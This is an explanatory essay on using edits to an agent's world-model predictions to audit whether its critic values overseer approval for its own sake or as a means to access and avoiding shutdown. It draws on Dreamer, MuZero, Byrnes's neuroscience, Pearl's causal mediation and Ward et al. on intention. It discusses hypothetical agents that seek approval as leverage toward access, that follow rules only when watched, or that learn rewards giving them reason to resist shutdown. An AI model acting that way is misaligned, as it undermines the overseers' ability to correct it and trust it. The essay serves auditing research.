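# Editing a World Model's Predicted Consequences to Test What a Critic Values

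## The question and the parts of the agent

A prediction edit deliberately changes what an artificial agent expects to happen without changing the agent's environment. Such an edit could test why the agent values something. Removing the expected consequences should lower the value if the agent cares only about those consequences, but not if it values the thing for its own sake. The idea draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. It also has a precedent in psychology, where experimenters change what an outcome is worth to an animal and watch what the animal does next.

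Suppose that an AI agent seeks human approval. It does careful work, admits its mistakes and checks that its overseers are content. Overseers who approve of the agent give it more resources and wider access to computer systems, and they are less likely to shut it down. An auditor wants to know whether the agent would still seek approval if it believed that approval brought none of these benefits. The auditor can't learn this by watching the agent while approval still brings them, because an agent that cares about approval and an agent that cares about access both have reason to behave well. The two would behave differently later, perhaps after finding a way to get access without anyone's consent, but by then the answer would be less useful. To test the agent sooner, the auditor could use a prediction edit, which involves finding where the agent represents the consequences of approval, changing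 that prediction, and comparing the value the agent puts on approval before and after.

A thing's terminal value is the value it has for an agent apart from anything it leads to. Its instrumental value comes from what the agent expects it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and an AI assistant that sees only her choice cannot tell which. The paper finds that, in certain environments, an agent that treats a person's instrumental goals as terminal produces highly undesirable outcomes. An auditor has the same problem with the roles reversed, because here a human is trying to work out what an AI agent values. A further complication is that approval may have both terminal and instrumental value for the agent.

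### World model, critic and reward function

The test assumes an agent with separate parts for predicting and valuing. The world model predicts what will happen, given a situation and an action. The critic, also called a value function, is a learned part that scores how good a situation, plan or thought is, and its score is called a valuation. The critic learns from a reward function, a signal that designers or innate drives fix in advance. One can take the reward function to express terminal goals, but the critic also values whatever tends to lead to reward. A key that opens the only door to a prize gets a high valuation even if the reward function gives no reward for keys. So a high valuation of approval doesn't by itself tell the auditor whether approval is a terminal goal or just tends to lead to reward.

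Dreamer, a line of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, has all of these parts in plain view, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a compact account of them. The world model compresses each situation into a latent state, an internal numerical summary from which it predicts. It can then run forward from one latent state to the next without touching the real environment, and the sequence of imagined states is a rollout. At each imagined step an actor, the part that chooses actions, picks an action and the world model predicts a reward. The critic learns from the target

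$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat{r}_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $z_{t+1}$ is the next latent state, and $V(z_{t+1})$ is the critic's estimate of that state's value. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The setting $\lambda$ divides the weight between the critic's estimate for the next state and the rewards further along the rollout. When $\lambda$ is 0, the target uses one predicted reward and then the critic's estimate; when it is 1, the target uses the imagined rewards through the end of the rollout. The book's sample code sets $\lambda$ to 0.95, which gives the rollout most of the weight. The consequences that the world model predicts for approval therefore affect the value that the critic learns to assign to approval.

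*R2-Dreamer* (2026), a recent Dreamer variant, starts its rollouts from latent states that the model infers from stored experience, and trains its critic on both the rollouts and the recorded episodes. A critic trained this way gradually learns from both the world model's predictions and what really happened.

Other designs use prediction and valuation together when the agent chooses an action. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a language-model agent pursues a goal in a text environment. The agent samples four candidate actions, and a world model predicts the observation that would follow each. The critic then scores each resulting state by estimating the eventual outcome, and the agent can take the action with the best score. Editing a prediction immediately changes the critic's input, so this design is better suited to a prediction edit.

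### Byrnes's account of a brain-like agent

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out in some detail how a critic might come to value approval. Byrnes's theory, as Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes it, divides the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem learns from experience during the animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired by the genes and holds the innate drives. Byrnes thinks engineers may one day use similar learning algorithms to build artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad competence of a person. The neuroscience is Byrnes's own synthesis, not a consensus.

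In this account the critic gives each thought a score, which Byrnes calls valence. A thought may be a plan, a memory, a perception or an imagined future, and the agent builds it from concepts in its world model. A thought with positive valence stays in mind and can steer action, while one with negative valence is replaced by another. *Valence & Normativity* proposes that the learned part of the score is roughly a weighted sum of the valences of the concepts in the thought. For example, the valence of the thought of a teddy bear on a bed depends on the valences of that particular bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and so on, with weights that depend on what the thinker attends to.

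The critic's value for the plan "finish this task well, so that the overseer is pleased and grants me access" would likewise depend on several concepts, including the pleased overseer and the access. The total does not show how much each contributes. Editing the predicted outcome to remove access would subtract its contribution and leave whatever value the critic places on the pleased overseer.

According to Byrnes, the idea of a pleased overseer acquires its value through credit assignment, the process that attaches valence to concepts. To a first approximation, whatever thought is active when reward arrives gets the credit. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may credit hard work or lucky underwear. The process also favours whichever explanation comes first. Once the critic can predict the reward from one concept, the error that drives learning disappears, so an equally good concept that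 turns up later gains little valence.

This matters for the approval case because, if approval and access have always arrived together, valence may have become attached to either one, depending on what the agent happened to be thinking about, and a complete record of its rewards would not show which. Approval may also keep its valence after it stops being useful, because the critic may hold a stored value, a valuation learned from past consequences and kept without consulting current predictions. It is disputed whether a critic built this way distinguishes means from ends at all.

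The learned score is only what Byrnes calls a "valence guess". The steering subsystem usually uses this guess because it has no better information, but an innate drive can override it. Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels cold downstairs and thinks of a sweater upstairs. During the half-minute on the stairs, nothing good has happened yet, and the guess alone keeps the person walking. When the sweater goes on, innate circuits that respond to warmth supply the actual valence, and any difference between that and the guess corrects the critic for next time. Overrides can also act on a thought alone, which is how Byrnes explains why the thought of an enemy's defeat can be pleasant even though the concept of the enemy has negative valence. An auditor who measured only the learned guess could therefore miss an innate drive that responds directly to approval.

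Byrnes argues that the critic scores a plan's predicted consequences with its present settings, not by how much reward the agent expects the plan to bring. Its scores can therefore disagree with the world model's predictions of future reward. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would produce very intense feelings, yet finds the thought of taking it close to neutral. That knowledge is in the world model, but it does not correct the critic. Reading about a drug barely changes the critic's settings, but using it changes them a great deal, which is why people become addicted to cocaine by taking it and not by reading about it.

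On Byrnes's account, if the auditor edits the agent's prediction of its own future reward so that it expects no reward from approval, the critic's valuation may not change, for the same reason that knowing the pharmacology of cocaine doesn't change it. Editing a consequence that the critic already scores highly, such as access, is much more likely to change the valuation.

### Approval as an end and approval as a means

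Byrnes thinks that humans have an innate drive that makes them want approval for its own sake. Byrnes calls this drive Approval Reward in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. For example, someone dealing with Zoe feels good when Zoe seems to feel good, and bad when Zoe seems to feel bad. The drive also generalises to imagined reactions, so a person can feel a little reward from picturing what a friend would think. Byrnes traces pride, norm-following and much of people's self-image to this habit. On this account, the reward function responds to the contents of thought as well as to outward events.

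A rival account of the same behaviour treats approval as a means to something else. Suppose someone brings Zoe good news. On Byrnes's account, the messenger values Zoe's happiness in itself, and any improvement in Zoe's opinion of the messenger is incidental. On the rival account, the messenger wants prestige and values Zoe's happiness because it will raise the messenger's standing. Byrnes regards the disagreement as minor, since both accounts predict more or less the same behaviour. An auditor, however, needs to know which account is right, and a prediction edit is designed to distinguish them. If the edit removes the expected gain in standing but keeps Zoe's happiness, the two accounts make different predictions about how good the errand will seem.

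Byrnes does not expect an artificial agent to acquire Approval Reward merely because people reward it for good conduct. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules, Byrnes predicts that the robot would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a ruthless and deceptive streak underneath, and would take no pride in following the rules when nobody is looking. If so, the auditor has reason to edit not only the agent's prediction of what approval brings, but also its prediction of whether anyone will find out what it did. A robot of this kind should lose interest in the rules once it expects that nobody will find out.

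Byrnes thinks reinforcement-learning agents will lack Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes still describes the question of what code would produce good prosocial motives as unsolved. Language models are a less clear case, because they learn largely by imitating people and show some of the behaviour one would expect from Approval Reward. Byrnes declines to side with either the optimists about AI alignment, who find this encouraging, or the pessimists, who reply that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more capable.

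### Why edit the prediction and not the world

The auditor could instead change the facts by arranging for approval to bring nothing, letting the agent find out, and seeing whether it still tries to please. The results of such experiments can be hard to interpret because the agent may not have registered the change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put a language-model agent in a grid world where it reliably fetched a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key no longer had any use, yet it still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The agent may have put some value on the key itself, but it may just as well have failed to register that the key was useless. The result fits both explanations because the experiment controlled the facts of the grid but not what the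 agent expected the key to do.

More generally, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce identical behaviour. An observer can at least guess at an animal's goals, since hunger and fear are reasonable bets, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. A successful prediction edit would fix one of these unknowns by setting what the agent expects from approval, so any value that remains would have to come from something else.

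Staged events also have to be convincing. To make the agent believe that approval no longer brings access, an auditor would have to stage a run of episodes in which approved agents got nothing, and a capable agent might recognise the staging and adjust its behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) placed language-model agents in seven simulated computer-terminal scenarios, varied how useful a questionable step would be, and found that this usefulness affected their behaviour. It could not rule out that models recognised a test without the transcripts showing it, and it describes its benchmark as a record of what models do, not of their latent goals. A prediction edit is still deceptive in one sense, because it plants a false belief, but it involves no staged events for the agent to see through.

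The edit is also meant to change less than real experience would. An agent that lives through a month of unrewarded approval learns more than the intended lesson. It may also learn that its overseers are stingy or do not keep their word. Its critic keeps learning during that month too, so a lower valuation at the end might reflect new disappointments rather than a change in what the agent predicts. With an edit, the auditor can hold the critic fixed and alter one expectation at a time, such as first access and then safety. This advantage holds only if the edit does not disturb the agent's other beliefs.

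### Whether anyone has run the test

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full test. In that test, researchers would edit what a world model predicts will follow from something valued, without changing the environment or the critic. They would measure the critic's valuation before and after the edit, and check the model's other beliefs.

The nearest published measurement is in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), which studied an agent trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. The researchers altered one component of the agent's observation at a time and compared the critic's valuations with the order implied by the game's rules. The critic had learned that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and that the value of water depends on how much the agent has already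 drunk. So a critic's valuation can closely track how useful something is, and researchers can measure this by changing one input. But the researchers changed only what the agent saw. The agent had no separate world model whose forecasts could be edited, and a critic that responds to a visible pickaxe may not respond to a changed prediction of what the pickaxe will lead to.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* includes similar experiments. They replace the predictions entirely, by having the critic score next states from an untrained world model, a trained one, or the environment itself. Their purpose was to measure how often the agent would succeed at its tasks, not to learn what the critic valued or why.

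## What the edit should do to the valuation

To interpret a prediction edit, an auditor has to know beforehand how the valuation would change under each explanation of why the agent seeks approval. For simple cases, reinforcement learning's standard value equation gives the answer. It defines the value of a situation $s$ as the reward that $s$ brings at once plus the discounted value of what comes next:

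$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s')$$

The sum is over the possible next situations $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability the world model assigns to each. A prediction edit changes $P$ but not the reward $r(s)$, the discount $\gamma$, or the value to the agent of having access.

### A worked example

Suppose that the discount is 0.9, that access to more computer systems is worth 10 to the agent, and that going without it is worth 0. The world model predicts that access follows approval with probability 0.8. It also predicts that access follows the absence of approval with probability 0.1, since overseers sometimes grant it for other reasons. If approval itself brings a reward of $r_A$ and its absence brings none, then

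$$V(\text{approval}) = r_A + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 = r_A + 7.2$$

$$V(\text{no approval}) = 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.9$$

Approval's advantage is the value with approval minus the value without it, $r_A + 6.3$. (In reinforcement learning, "advantage" usually means the value of an action minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it.) The advantage is a better measure than the value with approval by itself, because an edit that made the agent more pessimistic about everything would lower both values, and the subtraction would cancel the change.

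Now the auditor lowers the probability of access after approval from 0.8 to 0.1, so that both probabilities are 0.1 and approval makes no difference to access. What happens to the advantage depends on why the agent valued approval:

- If approval is only a means to access, $r_A$ is 0 and the advantage falls from 6.3 to 0.
- If approval is a means to access and also has a terminal value of 2, the advantage falls from 8.3 to 2.
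- If the critic learned the 6.3 from past benefits and has stored it, the advantage stays at 6.3, because the critic does not consult the prediction.

An advantage that stays at 6.3 could also mean that the agent cares about approval for its own sake, with a terminal value of 6.3, and doesn't care about access at all. The edit alone can't distinguish this agent from the one with a stored value, but letting the critic relearn under the edited predictions might.

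Mixed cases are harder to tell apart. A critic that gave equal weight to a stored value and to current predictions would lower its valuation from 6.3 to 3.15. An agent with a terminal value of 3.15, for which access was worth only 5, would show the same fall. The auditor can distinguish them by having the critic score access separately. If access is worth 10, the equation predicts a fall of $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 10 = 6.3$, or 0.9 for every 0.1 of probability that the edit removes. A smaller fall means the critic relies partly on stored value or the edit did not fully take effect.

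### Removing the difference that approval makes

Setting the probability of access after approval to 0, while leaving the probability without approval at 0.1, would make approval reduce the chance of access. The agent that values approval only as a means would then score it at $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$ and appear to disvalue it, although it gives approval no value of its own. The agent with a terminal value of 2 would score approval at 1.1, so the test would understate that value by nearly half.

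| Agent | Advantage before | Both probabilities 0.1 | 0 after approval, 0.1 otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval is only a means | 6.3 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Approval is a means and has a terminal value of 2 | 8.3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| The critic has stored the 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes a similar problem in medicine. A drug gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work without this side effect. Imagining a world with no headaches would give the wrong answer, because patients also get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for those too. The manufacturer has to remove only the headaches that the drug causes. Similarly, the auditor has to remove only the access that approval causes and leave the 0.1 that would exist without approval.

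In this example, any shared probability would work because the two access terms cancel. The auditor could set both probabilities to 0 or to a value that preserves the overall probability of access.

### A critic that adds up concepts

The critic in Byrnes's account adds up weighted concepts instead of using the value equation. Suppose approval has a weight of 4 and access has a weight of 5, and access counts in proportion to how likely it seems. Approval's advantage is $4 + 5 \times (0.8 - 0.1) = 7.5$. When the edit sets both probabilities to 0.1, the access term becomes zero and the advantage falls to 4.0.

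The critic has responded to the edit as it should, but the auditor cannot tell from the result where the remaining 4 came from. An innate drive may have rewarded approval directly, or approval may have gained its value from years of bringing access. *Valence & Normativity* describes how this second process could work. If opening Twitter has often led straight to a "like" notification, the learning algorithm moves the valence of opening Twitter closer to that of the notification. The same happens when one thought regularly leads to another, even if nothing in the outside world connects them. An agent that habitually thought of access just after thinking of approval could therefore come to value approval more, whether or not the access arrived.

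The form of the edit also matters with a critic of this kind. If the edited agent thinks "approval will not bring me access", the concept of access is still active, and a simple weighted sum might still add most of its 5. Byrnes discusses a similar puzzle about people who look forward to avoiding traffic, and suggests that they mostly picture clear roads rather than traffic jams. It would be safer to remove access from the imagined future than to add the thought that it won't come.

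### Direct and mediated effects

Pearl's paper also gives the general form of the test. One event can affect another directly, or through something in between, which statisticians call a mediator. Let $x$ stand for approval and $x^*$ for its absence, let $z$ be whether access follows, and let $Y$ be the valuation. When nothing else influences both approval and access, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = \sum_z \big[E(Y \mid x, z) - E(Y \mid x^*, z)\big]\, P(z \mid x^*)$$

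$$\text{mediated} = \sum_z E(Y \mid x^*, z)\,\big[P(z \mid x) - P(z \mid x^*)\big]$$

The direct effect is the change in value from adding approval while the probability of access stays at its level without approval. Setting the probability of access to 0.1 both with and without approval isolates this effect, which is $r_A$ in the worked example. The mediated effect is the change in value from raising the probability of access from 0.1 to 0.8 without adding approval. Certain access without approval is worth 9 after discounting, so the mediated effect is $9 \times 0.7 = 6.3$.

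When the effects are linear, the direct and mediated effects add up to the total, as 2 and 6.3 add up to 8.3. Otherwise, they may not. Suppose that approval has a terminal value of 2 and that access is worth 10 to an approved agent but only 6 to an unapproved one, perhaps because overseers watch unapproved agents more closely. The total advantage is then 8.66, the direct effect is 2.36 and the mediated effect is 3.78. The remaining 2.52 belongs to neither effect alone.

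The shared probability also affects the advantage in this case. The advantage is 2, the terminal value, when both probabilities are set to 0. It rises to 2.36 at 0.1 and 4.88 at 0.8, because approval still makes access more useful whenever access arrives. Pearl warns investigators to choose the mediator's level carefully in nonlinear systems. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) treats Pearl's direct effect as a special case of a "standardized" effect, for which the investigator may choose another distribution for the mediator. An auditor should therefore report which probability the edit used, and preferably try more than one.

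Pearl's direct effect is hard to measure in people. To find it for one patient, a doctor would have to know how much aspirin the patient takes without the drug, and then give the drug while holding the aspirin at that level. This means testing the same patient twice, and the first test may change the patient. But an auditor can restore a saved copy of an artificial agent and run it again from exactly the same state.

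Approval can benefit the agent in ways other than giving it access. Suppose that the agent wants approval purely as a means, expects a 5% chance of shutdown after approval and a 25% chance without it, and values shutdown at $-15$. Avoiding shutdown then adds $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 15 = 2.7$ to the advantage, for a total of 9.0. Editing access alone leaves an advantage of 2.7, which an auditor who had not thought of shutdown might mistake for terminal value.

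The value that remains after an edit is therefore an upper bound on terminal value. It includes any terminal value, any stored value, and any benefits from routes that the auditor left unedited. Editing more routes can lower the bound. The bound holds only if the unedited routes do not harm the agent on balance. For example, if approval also brought extra work that the agent wanted to avoid, the negative value of that work could offset some of the terminal value.

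Pearl defines path-specific effects for cases with several routes. The method changes the inputs to the variables along a route, rather than fixing their values, so that some parts of the model respond to the new event while the others respond as if it had not happened. In an agent, the part that predicts access would run as though there had been no approval, while the critic would still see the approval. The prediction would then be 0.1 in ordinary situations and some other figure in unusual ones, and the auditor would not have to choose a number for each.

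### Intentions and instrumental goals

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a similar comparison to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intended to get it. But he would still light it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

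In the formal version, the agent follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, and could have followed an alternative $\hat{\pi}$. Leaving out a condition about particular circumstances, the agent intends the outcomes in a set $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_\pi}\Big]$$

and no smaller set would do. The left side is the utility that the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ still turned out as they do under $\pi$. The set can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but prefer to keep her money if giving brought only one of the three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the smallest set leaves that out.

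In the worked example, applying the definition means raising the probability of access without approval from 0.1 to 0.8, the same as with approval. For the agent that wants approval only as a means, going without it is then worth 7.2, the same as having it. For the agent with a terminal value of 2, having approval is worth 9.2, still 2 more than going without. This edit therefore leaves the same difference between having and lacking approval as removing the access that approval brings.

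Ward and colleagues' definition deliberately includes instrumental goals, so an outcome that meets it may not be an end in itself. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off before it finishes. An auditor who found that an agent intends to win approval would still have to guarantee the results of approval, with or without the approval itself, and check whether the agent still valued it.

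The paper also proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if its causal model contains a path from its decision to the outcome and from there to its utility. Before editing, the auditor can therefore check whether the agent's world model connects approval with access. If it doesn't, an edit that removes the connection will change nothing, and the unchanged valuation won't be evidence about terminal value.

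These intentions depend on what the agent believes. In one of the paper's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Since an AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. The investigator changes the environment to guarantee an outcome and watches whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with the definition of intention if the agent makes the best choice after every such change and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. A stored value can violate the first condition, because the agent may keep working for approval after approval has stopped being useful.

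In the test, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped helping once the user already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised the recipe until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A prediction edit could be misleading in the same way if it changed what the agent attended to as well as what it expected.

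### When an agent treats a means as an end

An agent's reason for seeking approval can matter even if the agent behaves well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how, using an example with three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave has only a small chance, $\epsilon$, of succeeding. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches an instrumental goal, where it gets a reward of $-1$. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state, or it can stay and get $-1$ at every step.

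Suppose $M$ is 20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.19 per step, the best possible. Suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it is so useful. Under the mistaken reward, staying there earns 1 per step and moving on earns about 0.21, so the agent never leaves. Under the true reward, it gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

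The general result concerns a reward function $\hat{r}$ that mixes the true reward with the optimal value function $V_*$. Apart from a change of scale or a constant,

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $\beta$ is the degree to which the reward function confuses the two. For any fixed $\beta$ above 0, however small, an agent that maximises $\hat{r}$ ends up with the worst outcome in this environment once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

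The confusion can arise when engineers learn a reward function from people's choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the engineers assume that they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider the situation at the end of each stretch. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the method can learn the value function itself, up to a constant. Something like this happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function gave it reward for being near the top, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

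Two hypothetical cases in the paper are closer to the approval example. An AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn to value getting a patient to put off washing their hands for a minute, an early step in treatment. It could then repeat that step forever, since a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward. If people want an agent to shut down, a learned reward for steps towards shutdown could give it a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

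By the same mechanism, people who prefer approved behaviour because it usually comes with good work could end up training an agent to value approval for its own sake. A prediction edit on that agent should leave a large remainder, which would be correct because the agent values approval as an end, even though its trainers meant it as a means. It is less clear how common such agents are. The proof covers only the three-state example, and according to the paper, similar trouble should arise mainly where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit.

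### Whether the distinction fits a learned critic

The value equation separates an agent's reward for approval from its predictions about access. A learned critic outputs a single number and may not make the same distinction internally. Byrnes once held that brains, at least, do not. On that view, instrumental and final preferences are mixed, and the brain's algorithms process a high-valence thought the same way whichever kind of preference made it attractive.

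Byrnes gave the example of getting a first smartphone. At first Byrnes took it out only to check Twitter, and the thought of taking it out was attractive only because it included checking Twitter. After a while, credit assignment attached valence to taking out the phone itself, and Byrnes began reaching for it without knowing why.

In January 2026 Byrnes deleted this passage, saying that everything in it now seemed wrong, confused or redundant, but didn't specify which claims were wrong. The deletion is therefore not much evidence that brains do keep the two kinds of preference apart. Byrnes uses the distinction in the discussion under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, attributing most prestige-seeking to the innate drive called Approval Reward but allowing that people might also seek prestige as a means to an end.

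The phone example shows what a prediction edit can detect, whatever Byrnes now thinks of it. If the edit removed Twitter from the expected result, the new owner would leave the phone alone, but the habitual user would still reach for it. Only the new owner's current valuation depends on expecting Twitter, even if the critic outputs the same number for both people.

The edit cannot show how the valuation arose. *Valence & Normativity* warns against equating innate drives with terminal goals. A goal such as getting out of debt is made of learned concepts, while an innate drive is a circuit that sends a signal under certain conditions. Whether the agent values approval for its own sake can therefore mean two things: whether the reward function responds to approval directly, or whether the critic's present score for approval would survive the loss of everything approval is expected to bring.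 The two answers always agree in the value equation, because reward is the only source of value there apart from predictions, but they can differ in a learned critic. The weight of 4 in the earlier example might not depend on any current prediction and still come entirely from past access.

A prediction edit addresses the second question, which is probably the more useful one for an auditor who wants to know what the agent will do next week if approval stops leading to reward. An agent with a large stored value will keep seeking approval for a time, just as an agent with an innate drive would. The origin of the value matters more over a longer period, because a stored value that reward no longer supports should fade as the critic keeps learning.

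## Finding the predicted consequences inside an agent

To change the prediction that approval leads to access, an auditor must first find where the agent holds it. The auditor must also be able to change it without disturbing the critic, or the auditor couldn't tell from a lower valuation why the agent wanted approval. Both depend on how engineers built the agent, which the term "world model" doesn't specify. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, the term covers learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together, and one can even regard a policy as containing an implicit world model.

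Four designs cover most of the range:

| Design | Where the prediction is | Can an edit spare the critic? | When the valuation can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model with rollouts (Dreamer) | In the network that maps one latent state to the next | Yes | After the critic retrains, or at once if the auditor scores edited rollouts |
| Model trained only on rewards, values and good moves (MuZero) | In a similar network, which may merge events of equal value | Only in part | At the next search |
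| No separate model | Somewhere in the policy or critic, if anywhere | Perhaps not | Depends on the network |
| Language-model agent that predicts text | In a written sentence | Yes | At once |

### Models that imagine latent states

Dreamer's world model and critic are separate networks, so the auditor can edit the world model without changing the critic. Standard versions of Dreamer also learn to reconstruct observations from latent states, so the auditor can turn an imagined state into a picture to see what the agent expects.

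Dreamer's critic scores approval directly from the latent state, without a rollout, so editing the world model's predictions does not immediately change the score. In the worked example, one agent values approval only as a means to access. After the edit lowers the probability of access from 0.8 to 0.1, the critic's training target drops to 0.9, but the critic still scores approval at 7.2 and will approach 0.9 only as it trains on new rollouts. The auditor can avoid the wait by calculating the target from the edited rollouts. It would be sensible to record both the score and the target, because a gap that opens between them after the edit measures how much of the valuation the critic has stored.

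DeepMind's MuZero (2020) plays Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. Before each move it searches through imagined sequences of latent states, so an edit to those states could affect its choice immediately. But DeepMind trained the latent states only to predict rewards, values and good moves, not to reconstruct what the agent observes. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) counts MuZero among the algorithms that learn "value-equivalent" models, which can produce the right values without representing the right events. The paper gives the example of a maze with one prize, where a position at distance $d$ from the prize has value $\gamma^d$. A value-equivalent model may treat two positions at the same distance as one, because they have the same value.

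If access and a cash bonus were worth the same to such an agent and called for the same next moves, its latent states would not need to distinguish them, and the auditor could not remove one and keep the other. A more serious risk is that the auditor finds a pattern in the latent state that appears to represent access but represents high value. Removing that pattern would lower the valuation whatever the agent valued, so an agent that valued approval for its own sake would look like one that valued it as a means to access.

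### Agents with no separate model

Many agents have a policy, a critic or both, but no part trained to predict events. Two recent sets of theorems show when such an agent must still have learned a world model, meaning that an outsider could work one out from its behaviour or its values.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, start from behaviour. Their agent accepts goals as input, including sequences of up to $n$ subgoals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta$ measures how far it falls short. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and with rules that do not change. They then prove that the policy alone determines an approximate world model. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error in each transition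 probability is of the order

$$O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it outperforms a hopeless agent on long enough sequences of subgoals.

The proof supplies a method in which an auditor offers the agent two incompatible goals and notes which one it pursues. To test the link between approval and access, the auditor might ask the agent to win approval 100 times and either get access on at most $k$ of those occasions or get it on more than $k$. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice switches as $k$ passes 80, it is acting as though approval brings access about 80% of the time. In experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that failed badly at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*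 (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part.

This guarantee has gaps that matter for the approval case. Richens and colleagues prove that no information about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach with its next action, because one fixed policy can be optimal for those goals whatever the probabilities are. The relative error can also be very large for unlikely events. An agent could therefore perform well even if its world model contains almost no information about how approval affects a rare outcome such as shutdown.

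Letcher and colleagues, who include Richens, start instead from the values that an agent has learned. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts an agent's values until they fit its environment. Their method, P-learning, holds the values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it accounts for them. For each goal $g$, situation $s$ and action $a$, the model has to satisfy

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

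where $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value the agent gives to taking $a$ in $s$ when it pursues $g$, and the bracket is the worth of ending up in $s'$. The unknowns are the probabilities $P$. Each goal adds one equation, and with too few equations many different models fit equally well.

Suppose that seeking approval can lead to access, praise alone or nothing, which are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an agent. The agent values seeking approval at 7. It could be expecting a 70% chance of access and a 30% chance of nothing, or a 40% chance of access and a 60% chance of praise alone, since both give 7. Now suppose that trainers had also taught the agent a second goal, for which praise alone is worth 10 and the other outcomes are worth 0. For that goal, the agent would value seeking approval at 0 under the first expectation and 6 under the second, so we could use the two values together to work out what it expects.

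The theorems generalize this result. In a finite environment with random transitions, almost any set of reward functions determines the model uniquely if there are at least as many goals as states. If the investigator knows which $N$ outcomes can follow an action, $N-1$ goals are enough, so two are enough for the three-outcome example. When transitions are deterministic, a single goal is enough for almost every reward function. The maze is an exception because its one prize leaves many positions tied, but adding a little random noise to the rewards would break the ties. For random transitions, however, Letcher and colleagues construct environments with as few as four states in which no single reward function identifies the model, even from values for every policy and discount factor.

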